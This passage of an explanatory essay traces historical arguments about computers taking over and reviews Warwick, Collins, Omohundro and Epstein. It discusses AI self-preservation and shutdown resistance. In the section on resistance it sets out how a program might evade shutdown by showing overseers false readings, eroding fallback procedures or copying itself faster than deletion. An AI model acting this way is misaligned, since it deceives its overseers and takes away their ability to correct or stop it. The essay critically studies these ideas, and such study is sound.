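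Samuel had some reason to complain, since Wiener often wrote as if machines had wishes. In 1949, in a passage that Vice has published, Wiener warned that every degree of independence people give a learning machine is "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes". In the Science paper he compared machines to clever Greek slaves who ended up dominating their Roman masters. But the slaves had purposes of their own before anyone bought them, and Samuel denied that machines have such purposes.

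A better example in the same paper is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The owner goes bankrupt from a huge stock of bottles nobody will buy, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He loses control because he no longer checks on the factory. It is still following its program, and six months is plenty of time to notice the unsold bottles and stop production.

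### Machines that only give advice

Tebbutt's argument works even if computers only give advice and don't run factories themselves, provided the advice is usually good. People already used computers for linear programming, a method of finding the best plan when materials or machines are in short supply. He wrote that this was tedious by hand but "a doddle" with a computer, and that people were very inclined to act on the answer.

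A manager who has to make fifty products on twenty machines can check that the computer's plan doesn't need more hours than the machines have, but she can't tell by hand whether a better plan exists. Suppose the computer's plan is the right choice 95 times in 100, and her own would be right 80 times. If she can't recognise the five bad plans, she does best by following all 100. She is free to refuse, but she never has a good reason to. This may be what Tebbutt meant when he called the computers' recommendations "orders really".

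His story about an assassination that would prevent a third world war is a harder case, because even hindsight wouldn't show whether the computer was right. If somebody carried out the killing and no war followed, the killing might have prevented it, or there might never have been any danger.

Wiener was less sympathetic to people in this position. When U.S. News & World Report asked him in *Machines Smarter Than Men?* whether computers might one day get the upper hand, he said that the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness". The manager isn't lazy, since following the computer is her best choice. But the figure of 95 has to be based on evidence. By working out a few plans independently every month, her firm would notice if the figure fell to 70. Without such tests, people would go on trusting the computer out of habit. Andrew worried about this too, and cited the "millennium bug",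 the date error that people in 1999 expected to disable financial and other systems they had come to depend on.

In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner mainly asked how people might lose control of things that have no will. He used the title as a label for every view that technology is somehow out of human control. He conceded that the idea looked "patently bizarre", but a great many level-headed people held it, and he wanted to know what in their experience had suggested it.

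Winner decided that the idea of technology acting on its own filled a gap between the complicated systems people live with and their ability to make sense of them. Modern society has so many specialised parts that nobody understands how they all fit together, and electronics hides some of this complexity. Clerks once handled a bank's business, and somebody had to attend to each step. When a computer takes over, people no longer see the steps. They have to take such systems on faith, and Winner thought their way of understanding them was closer to religion than to science.

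Winner considered the objection that this ignorance is harmless, or even liberating, since nobody has to understand plumbing to use a waste disposal unit. He answered that people can do many things with such systems but have almost no say in how they are designed and run. Another objection came from the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who held that society doesn't need anyone to understand the whole, because many people make small changes to the parts they do understand. This is a serious difficulty for both Tebbutt and Winner, since most large institutions get by in roughly this way. Lindblom's argument stops being reassuring when a mistake spreads faster than people can make the small changes, which is where Wiener's point about time applies.

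Seymour Melman, who wrote about the arms industry, objected to the whole approach, arguing that people may be captives, "but only of other men". In the manager's case, somebody at head office chose what the program should count as the best plan, so perhaps she has lost control to head office rather than to the computer.

Winner thought such criticisms made a great deal of sense, but he also asked, in a passage quoted in The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy*, whether certain conditions govern a technological society whoever is nominally in power. One such condition may be what he called "reverse adaptation", which Mars Hill Audio explains as people adjusting their ends to suit the technical means they have. Head office might choose the lowest cost as its goal because the program can calculate costs, and gradually stop asking about anything the program can't calculate, without anyone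 deciding that only cost mattered. People would still be giving the orders, so Melman would be right in a sense, but the program would have shaped what they ordered.

### Consciousness and intelligence

A program can find the cheapest plan without being aware of anything, and Collins and Kevin Warwick both thought machines could also take over without awareness. Collins complained in Prospect that people dismissed the danger because computers could not replicate human consciousness. He called this a non sequitur. He wrote that mammals replaced the dinosaurs without replicating all their attributes, and that the differences between two species allow one to supplant the other. He thought a lack of consciousness might even be an advantage, because a computer could then "decide" to eliminate people without being restrained by conscience.

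The dinosaurs are a poor example of one species driving out another, since an asteroid impact was probably the main cause of their extinction. Collins also treated consciousness and conscience as if they went together, but some fully conscious people have very little conscience, and a program with no awareness can contain a rule that stops it from harming anyone. His main point is still sound. A computer can win at chess without being aware that it is playing, and nobody has shown that winning a larger contest would require awareness.

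Warwick agreed that machines may never be conscious in the way humans are, and thought they could become more intelligent than humans because they are different. According to Andrew, he also claimed that machines might have their own forms of consciousness and emotion. Andrew could easily imagine a machine that aims to preserve itself responding to a threat with a flurry of activity that looked like fear. He was less impressed by Warwick's discussion of consciousness itself, which Warwick promises for the book's sixth chapter but keeps very short.

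If consciousness doesn't matter, intelligence has to carry the argument. Warwick's reasoning had three steps:

1. Humans dominate other species because humans are more intelligent.
2. Machines will become more intelligent than humans.
3. So machines will dominate humans.

Andrew noticed that for most of the book Warwick equates intelligence with the power to dominate, and he found "a flavour of tautology" in this. By that definition, it is true that humans dominate other species because they are more intelligent, but this explains nothing. A prediction that machines will become more intelligent is then a prediction that they will gain power to dominate, and the evidence has to support that. Warwick's evidence was that computers calculate faster, remember more and can sense infrared and ultrasound. These are real advantages, but they do not amount to the power to dominate, just as owls do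 not dominate people by hearing better than they do.

Warwick could have avoided the tautology by defining intelligence as skills such as calculation and memory. He could then have easily shown that machines are overtaking people, but he would have needed separate evidence that such skills lead to domination. Andrew noted that Warwick used the word "intelligence" inconsistently and seemed to mean something else when he wrote about intelligent interactions between people and machines.

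He kept making the argument after Andrew's review. Times Higher Education's *Slaves of the machines* reported that *QI*, his later book about intelligence, acknowledges that there is no commonly accepted definition or measure of intelligence. He nevertheless maintained that intelligence had let people dominate other species and would let machines enslave people. His forecasts also assumed a single scale of intelligence. Bishop, a former colleague at Reading, recalls him predicting in 1997 that robots with the brain power of an insect would soon give way to robots with that of a cat, and then to machines as intelligent as humans.

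Years later, in Interalia Magazine's *Cyborgs and I*, Warwick gave a definition of intelligence that doesn't fit this scale. He said it is something like the mental processes a particular creature needs, which depend on how it senses the world and how it lives. By that definition, a cat is not a halfway stage between an insect and a person, and a machine could be very capable as a machine without ranking above or below anybody.

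## Why would a network turn against the people who built it?

A machine can be very capable and still have no reason to harm anybody, but Kevin Warwick tended to assume it would have one. In *The rise of robo sapiens* (Nelson, 1997), an article in the Mail & Guardian, he said that people could not control a machine about as intelligent as themselves, because "it will decide it doesn't want to be ordered around". Many people dislike taking orders, but intelligence alone doesn't explain the dislike, because people also descend from animals that competed for food and rank.

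According to Connor, Warwick also told the British Association in 1995 that people couldn't count on intelligent robots to be generous, since people are not generous to less intelligent creatures. This is a good reason not to rely on a machine's kindness. But people mostly harm animals because they want something, such as meat or land, so the comparison is a reason to expect harm only if machines want something too.

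Collins asked in Prospect whether assuming that computers would want to take over credited them with human traits. He answered with an argument that did not depend on their wanting to.

### An instruction to self-repair

Collins imagined a computer system built with an instruction to repair itself. The system would mend parts that had failed and scan for parts that might fail later. The scan would cover its surroundings, including the people at the edge of its operations who could still intervene. Collins concluded that the instruction would work much like a motive of self-defence and would create "behaviour similar to paranoia".

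The doubtful step in the argument is from replacing worn parts to acting against people. In an invented example, a computer looks after a pump that stopped twelve times last year: five times because a bearing wore out, four times because the power failed, and three times because an engineer pressed the stop button to clean the filter. If the programmer's instruction was "replace each bearing before it wears out", the engineer's stops are irrelevant to the computer's task. But if it was "keep stoppages to a minimum", she caused a quarter of them, and locking her out of the control room would reduce stoppages as surely as fitting a better bearing.

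Before people count as a fault, then, the system needs several things that Collins did not mention:

- It has to know that people exist and that something they do can stop it. A computer that only checks its own disks for errors doesn't know this.
- It has to class a deliberate shutdown with the breakdowns, although stopping a pump to clean it is part of running a pump.
- It has to put staying in operation above whatever the people want from it.
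- It needs some way of acting against them, with good enough odds that a failed attempt won't get it switched off sooner.

The programmer could try to protect the engineer by telling the computer not to count any stoppage she orders. The computer would then gain nothing by locking her out. But a pump that stands idle all year on her orders would now have a perfect record, so a computer able to mislead her would have a reason to report false faults to get her to stop the pump. As Collins believed, an instruction that looks harmless can have effects its author did not want, but those effects depend on the wording and on what the machine knows and can do.

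Andrew thought the greatest threat might come from computer networks that trade directly on the stock market. These networks pursue goals, and nobody checks what they do because checking would slow them down. He wrote that their goals could easily come to include self-preservation. He did not explain how, but a carelessly worded repair instruction is one possible way.

### Professor Yakuda's lecture

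Collins had already made a longer version of the argument in his novel *Computer One*, through the biology professor Enzo Yakuda. The title refers to a network that maintains itself, according to Kirkus Reviews' *Computer One* (1997), and Yakuda presents his theory in a lecture to a symposium on leisure. A reader transcribed the lecture in a comment on *Pursuant to Last Post's Comment Thread about Machine Suffering* (Watts, 2012), a blog post by the novelist Peter Watts.

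Yakuda begins with a dispute from the 1960s and 1970s over whether human aggression is innate. Konrad Lorenz, who studied animal behaviour, held that it was, while his opponents held that people become aggressive only when threatened. Yakuda rejects both views. Every organism has defences, such as an immune system, and a more intelligent organism detects threats earlier and in more detail. It is therefore more likely to strike before the threat arrives, which an onlooker would see as aggression. Yakuda summarises this as "defence plus intelligence equals aggression", and compares the two to ingredients that explode only when combined.

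Yakuda uses ants and bees to test the theory. A single ant has about as much nervous tissue as an insect that lives alone, but a colony has vastly more, so colonies ought to be more aggressive. He says that about 1 in 3,000 non-social insects dies in a fight with its own or a similar species, compared with nearly 1 in 3 of the highly social ones. He then applies this to linked computers, which he regards as a colony. He admits computers have not evolved defences, but expects self-repair to have exactly the same effect. He argues that the network will attack people first because only they can switch it off. In his view, the danger comes from "a healthy and fully functioning" system, not a broken one.

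These figures come from a character in a novel, who gives no source for them. Even if they are right, intelligence needn't be the explanation. A colony has a nest full of food and young that are worth stealing, and its workers mostly don't breed, so they lose little in evolutionary terms by dying to defend it. The theory also fits apes poorly. Chimpanzees and bonobos are about equally clever, but chimpanzees kill members of neighbouring groups far more often.

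Yakuda expects his audience to object that intelligence makes people peaceful. He answers that people are no cleverer than they were 5,000 years ago, and that they learned what tolerance they have in hindsight, after a great many deaths. In his view, a new computer would be intelligent but would lack that history. His example is his own country, Japan, which attacked Pearl Harbor in what he calls a pre-emptive defence and learned better only when its society lay in ruins. But a network that runs the planet could presumably read about Pearl Harbor and work out that striking first can be a mistake, without having to lose a war itself. It would therefore have reason to attack only when it was likely to succeed, and it would have little to gain from attacking while it still needed people to keep it going.

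The publisher's summary of *Computer One* on Goodreads describes Yakuda's nightmare that by raising the alarm he will bring about the annihilation he is warning against. The fear follows from his theory that the network attacks whoever seems likely to switch it off, since a speech that persuades people to consider doing so makes them more of a threat. Soon after his lecture, the mirrors of a solar power station focus on Yakuda and a colleague during a walk, killing the colleague and badly burning Yakuda. But the network was already making the atmosphere radioactive, so the lecture at most sped up its attack. The network also goes on to exterminate animals and plants, which Yakuda's theory doesn't explain, because they can't switch it off.

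Watts doubted that any machine would fight for its existence in this way. A computer has no limbic system, the set of brain structures involved in emotions such as fear, and he wrote that even self-awareness "doesn't necessarily imply an agenda of any sort". He made an exception for a program that copied a whole human brain, since it would presumably copy the fears too. His objection is strong against Warwick's machine, which resents taking orders, but weak against Collins's, which needs no fear because it acts on an instruction. A reader named Thomas Hardman wrote "It's just bookkeeping" in the comments under *Pursuant to Last Post's Comment Thread about Machine Suffering*, making the point that the machine wouldn't have to be angry.

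### From self-repair to any goal

Another reader referred Watts to a paper in which the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that even a robot built to play chess will resist shutdown unless its builders take special precautions. He explained why in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of his March 2008 lecture. He used "intelligent system" to mean one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever the goal is. A robot can't play chess when it is off, so a chess robot that can foresee this will act to stay on. For similar reasons, it will protect its goal from alteration and acquire space, time, energy and matter, which help with almost any goal.

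This version applies even if nobody tells the machine to repair itself, and however the programmer defines a fault. The machine still needs information about what a switch does and some way to act on it. How much it loses by being shut down also depends on its goal. A robot built to keep winning as many games as it can, indefinitely, loses a great deal if someone turns it off, whereas a robot built to finish one game loses nothing if it is turned off afterwards. Andrew gave the cruise missile as an example of a machine built to preserve itself, but it avoids enemy defences only so that it can explode at its target.

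Omohundro was describing what happens when designers take no precautions. He did not think this outcome was inevitable, and he ended by calling for systems that combine artificial intelligence with human values. Researchers now test AI models for resistance to shutdown, a test that would have been useless on the programs Collins knew.

### Two species in one niche

Collins argued from competition, without mentioning repair. He wrote in Prospect that species in different niches may live happily side by side, but when two occupy the same niche, one usually ousts the other. He believed that computers occupied every facet of the human environment, and he asked whether humans or computers would survive. Publishers Weekly's *Computer One* (1997) notes that Yakuda has the same worry in the novel.

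The biology is sound. In the 1930s the Russian biologist Georgii Gause grew two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled creature, in the same tubes on the same food, and one died out. When he put the losing species with a third one, which fed in a different part of the tube, both survived. Two species can therefore share a tube if they don't live on the same food. Collins showed only that computers and people were increasingly found in the same places, not that they competed for the same resources.

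People need food, clean water, breathable air and a narrow range of temperatures. Computers need electricity, metals, silicon and cooling. Their needs overlap mainly in electricity and land, and they compete for these only when there isn't enough for both. If a town has 100 megawatts of electricity, and its homes use 60 and its computers use 30, the town has enough. If the computers come to need 80, the town is 40 megawatts short. Even then, people lose out only if they no longer decide who gets the electricity. In the 1990s they did decide, and a firm ran a computer because it was worth more to the firm than the electricity it used.

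Omohundro's argument would have helped Collins here. If more energy and matter are useful for nearly any goal, a machine with an open-ended goal could always use more of them. It would then compete with people for resources that it did not strictly need.

Machines could also be dangerous if they and people need different things. Andrew cited James Lovelock's Gaia hypothesis, which holds that living things keep conditions on Earth suitable for life. He suggested that environmental damage might leave the planet's surface, like outer space, better suited to machines than to people, and he thought this made a takeover more likely. A machine that doesn't breathe has no reason of its own to keep the air clean. This fits the poisoned atmosphere of *Computer One* better than the shared-niche theory does, since two species that needed the same air would both have reason to protect it.

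Andrew made a related point about cars. They also kill many people, but they don't plan it, and their fate "remains linked to ours" because people make them and fill their tanks. As long as computers depend on people in the same way, they are more like cars than a rival species.

### The machines that are still running

The history *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018) shows that Butler was one of several writers who connected machines with evolution before there were computers.

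Warwick sometimes used "evolution" simply to mean that something better always comes along. He told Salon that something, probably intelligent machines, would eventually surpass people, and that this was "evolution". Collins did much the same in Prospect, observing that nervous tissue makes up more of the body in more advanced animals and speculating that the trend would end in a species that was wholly electrical, like a computer. But natural selection has no fixed end point. Brains use a lot of energy, and a species evolves a larger one only where the benefit outweighs the extra energy it uses.

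Warwick also made a better argument in *March of the Machines*, based on selection rather than progress. Machines might begin with no intention of taking over. But if they could modify themselves, some would happen to develop a "will to survive". Those machines would be more likely to resist when people tried to turn them off, so they would be the ones still running afterwards.

A network can turn against the people who built it without anybody wanting it to. Imagine 1,000 programs on a network, 10 of which have a fault that makes them restart after a shutdown. Every week the owners shut down half of the remaining ordinary programs, which stay off. The 990 ordinary programs fall to 495 after one week, about 248 after two, and about 8 after seven. All 10 faulty programs are still running, and they are now the majority.

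The result changes if, each week, the owners replace the programs they shut down with copies from a master disk that doesn't have the fault. Every week then starts with 990 ordinary programs, and there are never more than 10 faulty ones. Surviving shutdown helps a kind of program spread only if the next generation is copied from the survivors. As long as people choose what to copy, they can select for obedience, as farmers have done with cattle for thousands of years. Warwick's argument therefore works only if machines make their own copies or owners don't notice what they are copying.

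Andrew doubted that machines could adapt nearly as well as living things do. Researchers had made impressive claims for programs that evolved in simulations, but he questioned whether such programs had much to do with real-world evolution, because their simulated surroundings were so simple. He thought Warwick's small robots, which improved over successive generations, gave at least some sense of the process. Selection of this kind could work in principle, but neither the robots nor the simulations showed that it would work quickly enough to threaten anybody.

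### Firing first

In his article of 7 March 1997, Warwick described machines that are not hostile to their builders. He imagined a defence system that responds to an attack by launching missiles or pilotless planes without human action. If the system were intelligent, he wrote, it might decide to fire before the enemy did, particularly if the enemy had an intelligent system too. War would become "a chess game for machines, with humans as the pawns".

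A simple game shows when this would happen. Countries A and B each have such a system, which can wait or fire. The numbers are invented and measure how well each country does, with A's result first.

| | B waits | B fires |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | −100, +10 |
| **A fires** | +10, −100 | −80, −80 |

If B waits, A gets +10 by firing and 0 by waiting. If B fires, A gets −80 by firing and −100 by waiting. So A does better by firing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both fire, and each country ends up at −80, although both could have had 0. Making the systems more intelligent would not help, because firing is the better choice for each separately.

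All of this depends on the +10. Suppose that enough of the victim's missiles survive a surprise attack to hit back, so that a country which fires first gets −20. If A expects B to wait, A now does better to wait as well. If A expects B to fire, it should still fire. What A should do depends on the probability *p* that B is about to fire:

- Waiting gives A an average of −100*p*.
- Firing gives A an average of −20(1 − *p*) − 80*p*, which is −20 − 60*p*.

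Firing is better when *p* is more than one half. If a surprise attack would destroy nearly all of B's missiles, so that A loses only 5 by firing first, the threshold falls to one fifth. During the Cold War, both superpowers hid missiles in submarines, partly so that no first strike could destroy them all. In the game, this meant ensuring that firing first would never be worth +10.

Warwick left out retaliation, which is the main reason two intelligent systems might both wait. But even with submarines able to retaliate, a false alarm can push A's estimate of *p* over the threshold, and an automatic system that acts in seconds gives nobody time to discover the mistake. B's system may then detect A's preparations and raise its own estimate. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling analysed this kind of mutual alarm between human commanders. Yakuda describes something similar in his lecture, where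 one society mobilises in defence, its neighbour takes this for a threat and mobilises too, and each keeps outdoing the other until they fight.

Yakuda's dilemma has the same structure, with people on one side and the network on the other. His lecture makes people more likely to try to switch the network off. If the network isn't yet sure of their intentions, the warning might provoke it to attack.

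### Help from loyal machines

Warwick compared human brains, which cannot grow much, with machines and networks that can expand indefinitely. Andrew objected that he should have compared a breakaway group of machines with people working together with "loyal or enslaved machines", and he thought a takeover looked rather less likely on those terms. V. I. Medvedev and A. A. Aldasheva (2000) made a similar reply in the journal Human Physiology. They regarded machines as man-made human organs, which extend what people can do, and argued that if some machines rebelled, people could use others to fight them.

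Whether other computers can help contain one that turns on people depends on whether they fail independently or together. Suppose a country has 100 computers, each with a 1 in 100 chance of turning on people in any year. If they fail independently, about one does so in a typical year, and the other 99 can help deal with it. If they all run the same program, and whatever sets off one sets off the rest, nothing happens in 99 years out of 100, but in the remaining year all 100 turn on people and none are left to help. Both cases average one failure a year, but only the second could end in a takeover.

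The reply is therefore strong if the threat is a single rogue computer, but weak if it is Epstein's program, which copies itself through the Net. It would fail altogether if Collins's single organism ever formed. People would also need to find out in time which machines were still loyal.

Medvedev and Aldasheva added that people would program intelligent machines to share human goals. They thought a few machines might go wrong, but that this would be much like the existing problem of human maniacs, and they called Warwick's predictions of a rebellion "grossly exaggerated". The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a faulty machine might quickly make many copies of itself, which a human maniac can't do.

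Making machines loyal would not help in the war Warwick described, because every machine in it is already loyal to the side that built it. Andrew doubted that machines would deliberately take over, but he worried about this kind of disaster. He wrote that people are quite capable of persisting in a disastrous course while nominally in control, and that intelligent machines could lead them to disaster faster.

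## Could people not simply switch the machines off?

The obvious answer to a dangerous machine is to turn it off. Cahn (1994) gave this answer to Warwick Collins in a letter to The Spectator of 15 October, a week after the magazine published Collins's article "Not with a bang but a bleep". Cahn's letter, Partridge's letter about vacuum cleaners and the later essay in Prospect give a fair idea of what the article argued. Collins said the essay covered some of the same points.

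### Fingers, cables and factories

Cahn called the article scaremongering. He conceded that computers are fast, and that people foolish enough to take orders from them may get into trouble. He then made three separate claims:

- People have fingers, so they can turn computers off.
- People can break the connections between distant computers.
- Computers can design microcircuits, but only people can make them.

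The protections these claims describe work over different lengths of time. A switch stops a computer at once. Cutting a cable leaves the computers at both ends running but stops them from acting together. The third claim is no help in an emergency, because it means only that machines that got rid of people would eventually wear out, with nobody to build replacements. Collins answered this claim by predicting that computers would run factories.

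Cahn's joke about Garry Kasparov referred to his recent defeat by a computer program, Pentium Genius 2. The Independent's *Champion checked by silicon genius* reported that the program had knocked the world champion out of the Intel Grand Prix in the first round. Each player had 25 minutes a game, and the computer won the first game with eight minutes to spare. Kasparov could not beat the program in the time allowed, but anybody in the hall could have stopped it by pulling out the plug, because the power supply is not part of a game of chess. This is a good reason not to fear a chess program, however well it plays, but it is less reassuring when a program runs the power supply.

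Cahn also described the switch as "instant anaesthesia" or "reversible murder". Reversibility is important to his argument because people can turn a computer off on a faint suspicion, without proving that it is dangerous, if they can turn it back on tomorrow with nothing lost.

Collins replied on 22 October. He called the idea that one man's finger could turn off a huge network controlling power stations and hospitals one of the "more harmless eccentricities" in The Spectator's pages. He added that Cahn must have a remarkable finger, and that only lack of space prevented him from suggesting what Cahn should do with it.

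Apart from the insult, this answer contains two objections, that the network is too big for a single switch and that people can't do without what it runs. The objection about size is weaker, because Cahn had written of "operators" in the plural. Each operator could switch off their own machines, although somebody would have to tell them all when to do it.

Collins did not mention the claim about breaking connections, which is the most damaging to his theory. He argued in Prospect that full access to one another's data makes computers a single organism. If so, cutting the cables would end the organism, even though every computer in it would keep working.

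How hard this would be depends on the layout of the network. If six towns form a ring, each with a cable to its two neighbours, messages can go round the other way after one cable is cut, but a second cut divides the ring in two. If 15 cables instead connect every town to every other, isolating one town takes five cuts, and dividing the six into two groups of three takes nine. Engineers add spare routes on purpose so that a network keeps working when parts of it fail, and these routes also make it harder to cut deliberately. In the early 1960s Paul Baran, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, worked out how a network could go on carrying messages after a nuclear attack had destroyed many of its parts.

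### A switch that nobody has installed

Collins gave a fuller answer in Prospect, where he invited his readers to switch off the internet now. He wrote that they would find this much harder than it seemed. Somebody has to design, build and install a switch before anyone can use it, as with the light switch in a bathroom. He concluded that people who rely on switching the system off have the order wrong, because they will be able to do so only if they first agree that there is a threat and install switches because of it. Citing the switch as a reason not to worry therefore makes it less likely that anyone will install one.

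The bathroom light is an awkward example for Collins, since people fit light switches to save electricity and to be able to sleep, not because they have agreed that lights are a threat. Computers in the 1990s had power switches for equally ordinary reasons, and telephone companies could disconnect customers who hadn't paid their bills, but nobody had a way to operate all these switches together.

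Even that may require less building than Collins supposed. In January 2011 the Egyptian government cut nearly all of the country's internet connections for about five days, mainly by ordering its few internet providers to disconnect. The government didn't need prior agreement that the internet was a dangerous machine. But its orders had no force abroad, and no government could have ordered every provider in the world to disconnect.

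Collins's argument was stronger for switches that serve only to prevent a disaster, because people often install those after the disaster has happened. In 1988, the year after the crash that Collins described, the New York Stock Exchange adopted rules for halting trading after a steep fall. People can learn from a crash and install something better, but they might not be able to do so after a takeover.

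He also asked who should have the power to switch off the net, and whether it should be a national or an international body. He expected resistance, because people in liberal societies already had the right to communicate on the internet without interference from an arbitrary authority. A government with this power could use it against its critics.

Sharing control of the switch would reduce this risk but make a shutdown slower and less certain. Suppose three bodies judge independently whether the network has become dangerous. Each has an 80 per cent chance of voting for a shutdown when the danger is real, and a 10 per cent chance when there is none. The chance of a shutdown depends on how many votes the rules require.

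| Votes needed | Chance of shutdown if the danger is real | Chance of shutdown if there is none |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 99% | 27% |
| Two of three | 90% | 3% |
| All three | 51% | 0.1% |

Requiring two votes looks like a sensible compromise, so the political problem is not hopeless. But the figures hold only if the three bodies make their mistakes independently. If all three get their information from the network, one false report could mislead them all.

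### Too big and too useful

Kevin Warwick raised this objection to his own argument in his March 1997 article and gave two replies. He said that a country would be very vulnerable if it switched off its automatic defence systems, which he had described as systems that might fire first. He also thought switching off the internet was "Impossible, it is too big, we are too dependent on it". Tebbutt had similarly predicted in 1983 that people would have to trust the machines because "we'd have no choice".

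Warwick's claim was premature as a description of the internet in 1997, but much better as a forecast. Most people in Britain had never used the internet at that time, and shops and hospitals could largely have carried on with the telephone, the post and their own private networks.

The obstacles that these writers described are of four kinds:

- **Physical:** people have no means of stopping all the machines, or can't do it quickly enough.
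- **Economic:** people could stop the machines, but would lose more than they are willing to lose, whether in money, safety or lives.
- **Political:** nobody has the authority to order a shutdown, or the people who would have to act together don't agree.
- **Resistance:** the machine itself acts to prevent the shutdown.

Warwick's remark about the internet describes a physical obstacle to switching the machines off and an economic one. His defence system presents a political obstacle, and also an economic one if a country counts lost security as an economic loss. Two enemies could safely switch off their systems at the same moment, but each would need a way to check that the other had done so. Collins's internet has no off switch, which is a physical obstacle with a political cause.

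Of the four obstacles to switching machines off, only resistance requires the machines to be intelligent. Cars have no intelligence, yet they present the other three. Every car has an ignition key, but nobody could turn off all the world's cars this afternoon, because there are hundreds of millions of keys, many towns would soon run short of food, and no authority could give the order.

The difficulty of switching something off is not evidence that it has taken over, or that it is about to. Warwick moved too quickly from saying that people depend on the internet to saying that they will "lose control altogether". People have depended on cars for a century, and in that time have fitted seat belts, taken the lead out of petrol and closed some streets to traffic. They controlled cars in these ways without turning them all off.

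### A hospital on a Sunday night

A hospital, one of Collins's examples, shows how the obstacles combine. Suppose its network carries test results and calculates drug doses. On a Sunday night, a nurse notices two doses that look too high. She can't tell whether the program has a fault or the patients need unusual treatment.

If there is a fault, leaving the network on will seriously harm ten patients a day. If the staff turn it off, they will have to work with paper and the telephone, and the delays will harm one patient a day on average. Let *p* be the probability of a fault:

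- Leaving the network on harms an average of 10*p* patients a day.
- Turning it off harms 1 patient a day.

Turning it off is better when *p* is more than one tenth, so the staff should act even if they think a fault unlikely.

Five years later the hospital has thrown away its paper forms, and many of the staff have never worked without the network. Turning it off would now harm six patients a day, so the threshold for turning it off has risen to six tenths, even though the program is no cleverer than before. The switch still works, but because the hospital depends more on the network, the staff have to be fairly sure of a fault before it makes sense to use it. While they look for more evidence, patients may go on receiving the wrong doses. If the harm from a shutdown ever reached ten patients a day, leaving the network on would be at least as good even if everybody knew it was faulty, and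 Warwick's word "impossible" would be close to the truth.

The example also shows a flaw in Cahn's comparison to anaesthesia. The hospital can restart its computers on Monday in exactly the state they were in on Sunday, but it can't undo the harm to a patient whose test result came too late.

His neglected point about connections is stronger. Suppose the suspicious doses began when the hospital started to receive data from an outside laboratory. Disconnecting only that line might harm one patient every five days, so it would be worth doing if the chance that the line was to blame was above 2 per cent. A partial shutdown often does much less harm than a complete one, but it helps only if people cut the right connection.

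Somebody still has to order the shutdown. The nurse can turn off the screen in front of her, but the program keeps running. The computer manager can stop the program but isn't responsible for the patients. The senior doctor on duty is responsible for them but may not know which computer to stop, and the chief executive, who could instruct everybody, is at home asleep. The hospital could solve most of this with a rule that the doctor may order a shutdown and the manager must carry it out. The rule needs no new equipment, but like Collins's switch, it has to be in place before the emergency.

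The doctor may hesitate even with clear authority. If she orders a shutdown and a patient dies because a test result came late, everyone will know it was her decision. If she leaves the network on and a patient dies of a wrong dose, perhaps because of a misplaced decimal point, the program's supplier will probably get most of the blame. She may therefore wait longer than is good for the patients.

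The hospital can also make a shutdown less harmful by keeping its paper forms and having staff work without the network one night a month. If that reduced the harm from six patients a day to one, the threshold would go back to one tenth. A sensible hospital would do this whatever it thought about artificial intelligence, because networks also fail by accident. Hospitals own emergency generators for much the same reason. Collins overlooked this when he argued that every switch depends on prior agreement about the threat from computers. His argument is stronger for systems that nobody can practise doing without, such as a whole country's electricity supply.

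### When the machine resists

Resistance mostly works by making the other three obstacles worse. An intelligent program in the hospital could falsely show normal doses on the nurse's screen, keeping her estimate of *p* below the threshold. It could recommend that the hospital save money by giving up its paper forms, which would make a shutdown more disruptive. Or it could copy itself to a computer in another hospital, where the doctor's order would not apply. No hospital program of the 1990s could do any of this.

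Robert Epstein gave the clearest example of a machine that could avoid being switched off by copying itself. According to the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, he told Charles Platt in 1995 that an artificial intelligence would spread through the Net, mutating as it spread, and that there would be no way to turn the copies off "because they'll be moving through wires near the speed of light".

His reason is a poor one. A telephone call also travels through wires at a large fraction of the speed of light, and anyone can end it by hanging up. A program does nothing until it reaches a computer and runs there, and people can switch that computer off.

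A better reason is that there would be many copies, and people might not be able to delete them faster than the program makes new ones. Suppose the program is on 1,000 computers and each copy makes one more every day, so that there are 2,000 copies after the first day. If the owners delete 40 per cent of the copies each day, 1,200 are left after the first day and the program keeps spreading. If they delete 60 per cent, 800 are left, and the program dies out in about a month without the owners ever having to find every copy at once.

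Platt asked whether such a program would be like a virus. Epstein rejected the comparison because viruses are "incredibly stupid". He compared the program instead to an alien intelligence that lands on Earth and announces that it is going to live with people, who will have to adjust. When all the copies of a virus are alike, a tool that finds one will find the rest. If the copies of Epstein's program altered themselves to avoid the tool, the owners might delete 60 per cent on the first day and 30 per cent a week later, and the program would begin to spread again. Epstein's prediction therefore depends more on the program's ability to hide than on how fast it spreads.

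Collins's argument about resistance fits badly with his argument about switches. He argued that a self-repairing network would treat people as a threat because they "retain a capacity to intervene", but later in the same Prospect essay he argued that people had no switch and little prospect of getting one. If so, people pose little threat to the network, and its instruction gives it little reason to act against them.

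He could have replied that people might still damage the network slowly, or might build a switch one day. But then the remedy he proposed would be risky, because by his reasoning a network that could detect threats would treat the installation of a switch as one. People would have to install it while the network was still too simple to recognise its purpose.

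## What did experiments and accidents of the time show?

Most of the machines in these arguments did not exist, but simpler communicating machines did. Kevin Warwick's department at Reading had small robots that passed what they learned to one another. Between 1987 and 1990, sudden failures disrupted three American networks: the stock markets, the early internet and AT&T's long-distance telephone system.

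An experiment or accident can show that an effect spreads faster than people can respond, that machines interact in a way nobody foresaw, or that they pursue goals nobody gave them. Engineers can usually repair a network with a fast or surprising fault, but a network with its own goals might resist the repair.

### The Seven Dwarfs

Ian Kelly, a doctoral student at Reading, built the robots known as the Seven Dwarfs, which he had designed with David Keating and others. On his web page, *Dr. Ian Kelly*, he joked that his research "basically consisted of playing with toys". Each robot had three wheels, stood about six inches high and weighed about 600 grams. It detected obstacles as a bat does, by sending out pulses of sound too high for people to hear and timing the echoes. If an echo returns after three thousandths of a second, the sound has travelled about a metre in total, so the obstacle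 is about half a metre away.

Warwick, Kelly and colleagues (1995), in *Behaviour and learning in completely autonomous mobile robots*, called the Reading robots completely autonomous because no cable connected them to extra power or a computer, and nobody steered them by radio. This is autonomy in the sense of working unattended. The robots could also learn, by a method that Kelly and Keating (1996), in *Shared experience learning on a pair of autonomous mobile robots*, described for two robots with a radio link:

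1. The robot's sensors point ahead, to the front left and to the front right. From their readings, it works out which of five circumstances it is in: no object near, an obstacle in the distance on the left or on the right, or an obstacle near on the left or on the right.
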